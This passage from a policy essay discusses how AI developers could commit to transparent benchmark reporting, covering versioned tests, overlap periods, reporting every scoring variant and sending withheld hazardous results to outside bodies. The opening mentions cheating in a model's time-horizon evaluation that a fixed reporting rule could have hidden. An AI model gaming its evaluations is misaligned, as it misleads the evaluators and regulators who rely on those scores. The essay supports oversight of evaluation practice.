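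A strict commitment to publish a fixed set of results could have hidden the cheating. Under a promise to publish only one time horizon, calculated by METR's standard rule, the report would have given 11.3 hours without mentioning cheating. With full discretion over what to disclose, a developer could show investors the 270-hour figure and a regulator the 11.3-hour one.

### Fixing the procedure and letting the tests change

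A promise that covers several future models is harder to make insincerely, but a fixed set of tests may not stay informative for that long. OpenAI's retraction came only about ten months after SWE-bench Pro launched. A developer could instead commit for years to a procedure for naming each model's tests shortly before its evaluation. The procedure would have to limit how the developer can change the tests.

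The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, has a guide for outside evaluators called *Best Practice*. It recommends giving tests version numbers that distinguish a redesign from a small adjustment or a bug fix. When evaluators refine a test's set-up, it advises them to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also advises them to adjust prompts and settings using only some of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, and keep the rest unseen for the final score.

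These rules stop a developer from altering a test silently or adjusting the set-up until the final score looks good, but they don't stop it from releasing a new version at a convenient moment. Advance notice helps with that. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised updated scores after human checks. It released the corrected set on 12 June, with a dated list of changes and a link to the old version.

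An *overlap period* lets readers connect an old test with its replacement. Suppose one model scores 70% on the old test and its successor scores 65% on the new one. Readers can't tell from these scores whether the successor is better. If the developer also runs the older model on the new test and it scores 45%, readers can see that the successor is better. If a developer must announce a test's retirement before a release and still publish that release's score on it, the developer can't drop the test because of a bad result in that release. But the developer still influences later results if it chooses the replacement, and it may have to publish one more score from a test it considers faulty.

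A developer that reports every scoring variant can't publish only the most flattering one. ARC Prize has promised to publish results from both harnesses from now on, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains how they differ. But the developer still decides which variants to run and which score to put in the headline, and few readers will look past the first of Astra's twelve scores. The developer should therefore name the main variant in advance and publish the others beside it.

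A commitment could require the developer to say whether a missing result was left out because the test was saturated, faulty, hazardous or never run. The developer could still pick a convenient excuse. Saturation is a weak reason to omit a result, since another 98% takes one line to report and a sudden fall would be news. A claim that the test is faulty is more believable if the developer made it before testing its own model, or if outsiders can check it. OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified holds up well because OpenAI named individual tasks and showed what was wrong with them.

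Results that are too hazardous to publish need to go to someone other than the public. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, what they can share with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and what developers need in order to fix a problem. A developer could promise to send every result it withholds from the public to a named outside body by a set date, and to publish the name of the test and the date of delivery. It could then no longer cite security as a reason to withhold a bad result from everyone.

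Often only a small part of the results needs to stay secret. OpenAI published Astra's cyber scores even though it had judged that the model reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also reported that Astra had found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing. It didn't identify them, but said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Those details become much less dangerous once the maintainers have fixed the software and users have updated it, so a rule on withholding should also specify when the secrecy ends.

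The developer would still decide what counts as hazardous unless the outside body had to agree. That body should at least be free to tell the public whether the withheld results contradict what the developer published.
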